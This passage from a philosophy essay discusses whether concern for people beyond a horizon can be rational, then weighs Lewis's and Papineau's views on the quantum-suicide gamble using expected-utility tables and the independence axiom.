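Anyone who cares about the passengers before they leave therefore has no reason to stop caring when they cross the horizon. This doesn't show that the passengers' fate matters, since the woman's brother could agree that the colony exists and not care. Suppose the builders could fit a spare reactor that the ship will need only after crossing the horizon, and that raises the colony's chance of surviving from 0.6 to 0.9. If the colony's survival is worth 100 to the mother, the reactor is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30 to her, although she will never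 learn whether it worked. If she valued it at 30 when it would be needed just before the horizon but at 0 when it would be needed just after, her concern for her daughter would depend on something that makes no difference to her daughter.

Once the ship has crossed the horizon, the mother's concern for her daughter can no longer guide any decisions, and the same is true of the woman's concern for the wood on the island. But the mother can still hope that her daughter is happy.

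### Branches in which you die

Quantum mechanics may provide another kind of place that can send nothing back. When a physicist measures whether a radioactive atom has decayed, the standard theory gives a probability for each result. On the many-worlds interpretation, which began with Hugh Everett in 1957, the world splits into branches and both results happen, each in a different branch. An observer in one branch can't in practice get news from the other. Each branch has a weight equal to the probability the standard theory gives its result.

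Suppose someone offers you a gamble on such an atom. You die instantly and painlessly if it decays, and you win a prize if it doesn't. How should you count the branch in which you die?

In *How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?* (2004), the philosopher David Lewis argued that if every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch, you should expect to survive. He reasoned that the dead experience nothing, so a branch in which you die contains no experience for you to expect. He found this more alarming than comforting, because people are badly injured in many of the branches where they narrowly survive.

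David Papineau argues in *Why You Don't Want to Get in the Box with Schrödinger's Cat* (2003) that you should not accept the gamble, even though you will experience only winning. On the ordinary view of chance, the gamble is bad because you might lose the rest of a good life. On the many-worlds view, you certainly lose it in one branch, and he thinks that this branch should count in proportion to its weight.

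The two rules disagree even if your own life has no value to you. In one example, refusing the gamble has a utility of 0, the prize is worth 20 to you, and your family's grief if you die is worth −60 to you.

| Option | Counting only branches where you survive | Weighting every branch |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble with a fatal branch of weight 0.5 | 20 | 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−60) = −20 |
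| Gamble with a fatal branch of weight 0.99 | 20 | 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × (−60) = −59.2 |

The first rule gives the same answer however large the fatal branch is and however much your family grieves in it. It leaves your family out because you won't be there with them. But if the many-worlds interpretation is right, your family in that branch is as real as the passengers on the ship. Lewis's claim doesn't justify leaving them out, because it is about what you should expect to *experience*. You could agree that you will experience only winning and still refuse, because you don't want your children to lose a parent in any branch.

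A Humean can object to the first rule too, because it violates the independence axiom. Suppose you can choose between a safe prize worth 10 and a gamble that kills you in branches with a total weight of 0.9 and gives you a prize worth 20 in the rest. If you count only the branches where you survive, the gamble is worth 20, so you prefer it. Now suppose a quantum coin toss decides whether you get the option you chose or nothing changes. The safe prize is then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. With the gamble, you survive in branches with a total weight of 0.55 but win in only 0.05, so it is worth 0.05 × 20 / 0.55, or about 1.8. You now prefer the safe prize, although the toss added the same chance of no change to both options.

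The woman's brother doesn't care about his own death or his family's grief, so he can avoid this fault by weighting every branch and giving the fatal one a utility of 0, the same as refusing. The gamble is then worth 0.1 × 20 = 2 to him, so he prefers the safe prize with or without the coin toss. But if there were no safe prize, he would take the gamble. This violates none of the axioms, so anyone who thinks he should refuse has to argue, as Parfit would, that his family's grief gives him a reason to refuse whether or not he cares about it.
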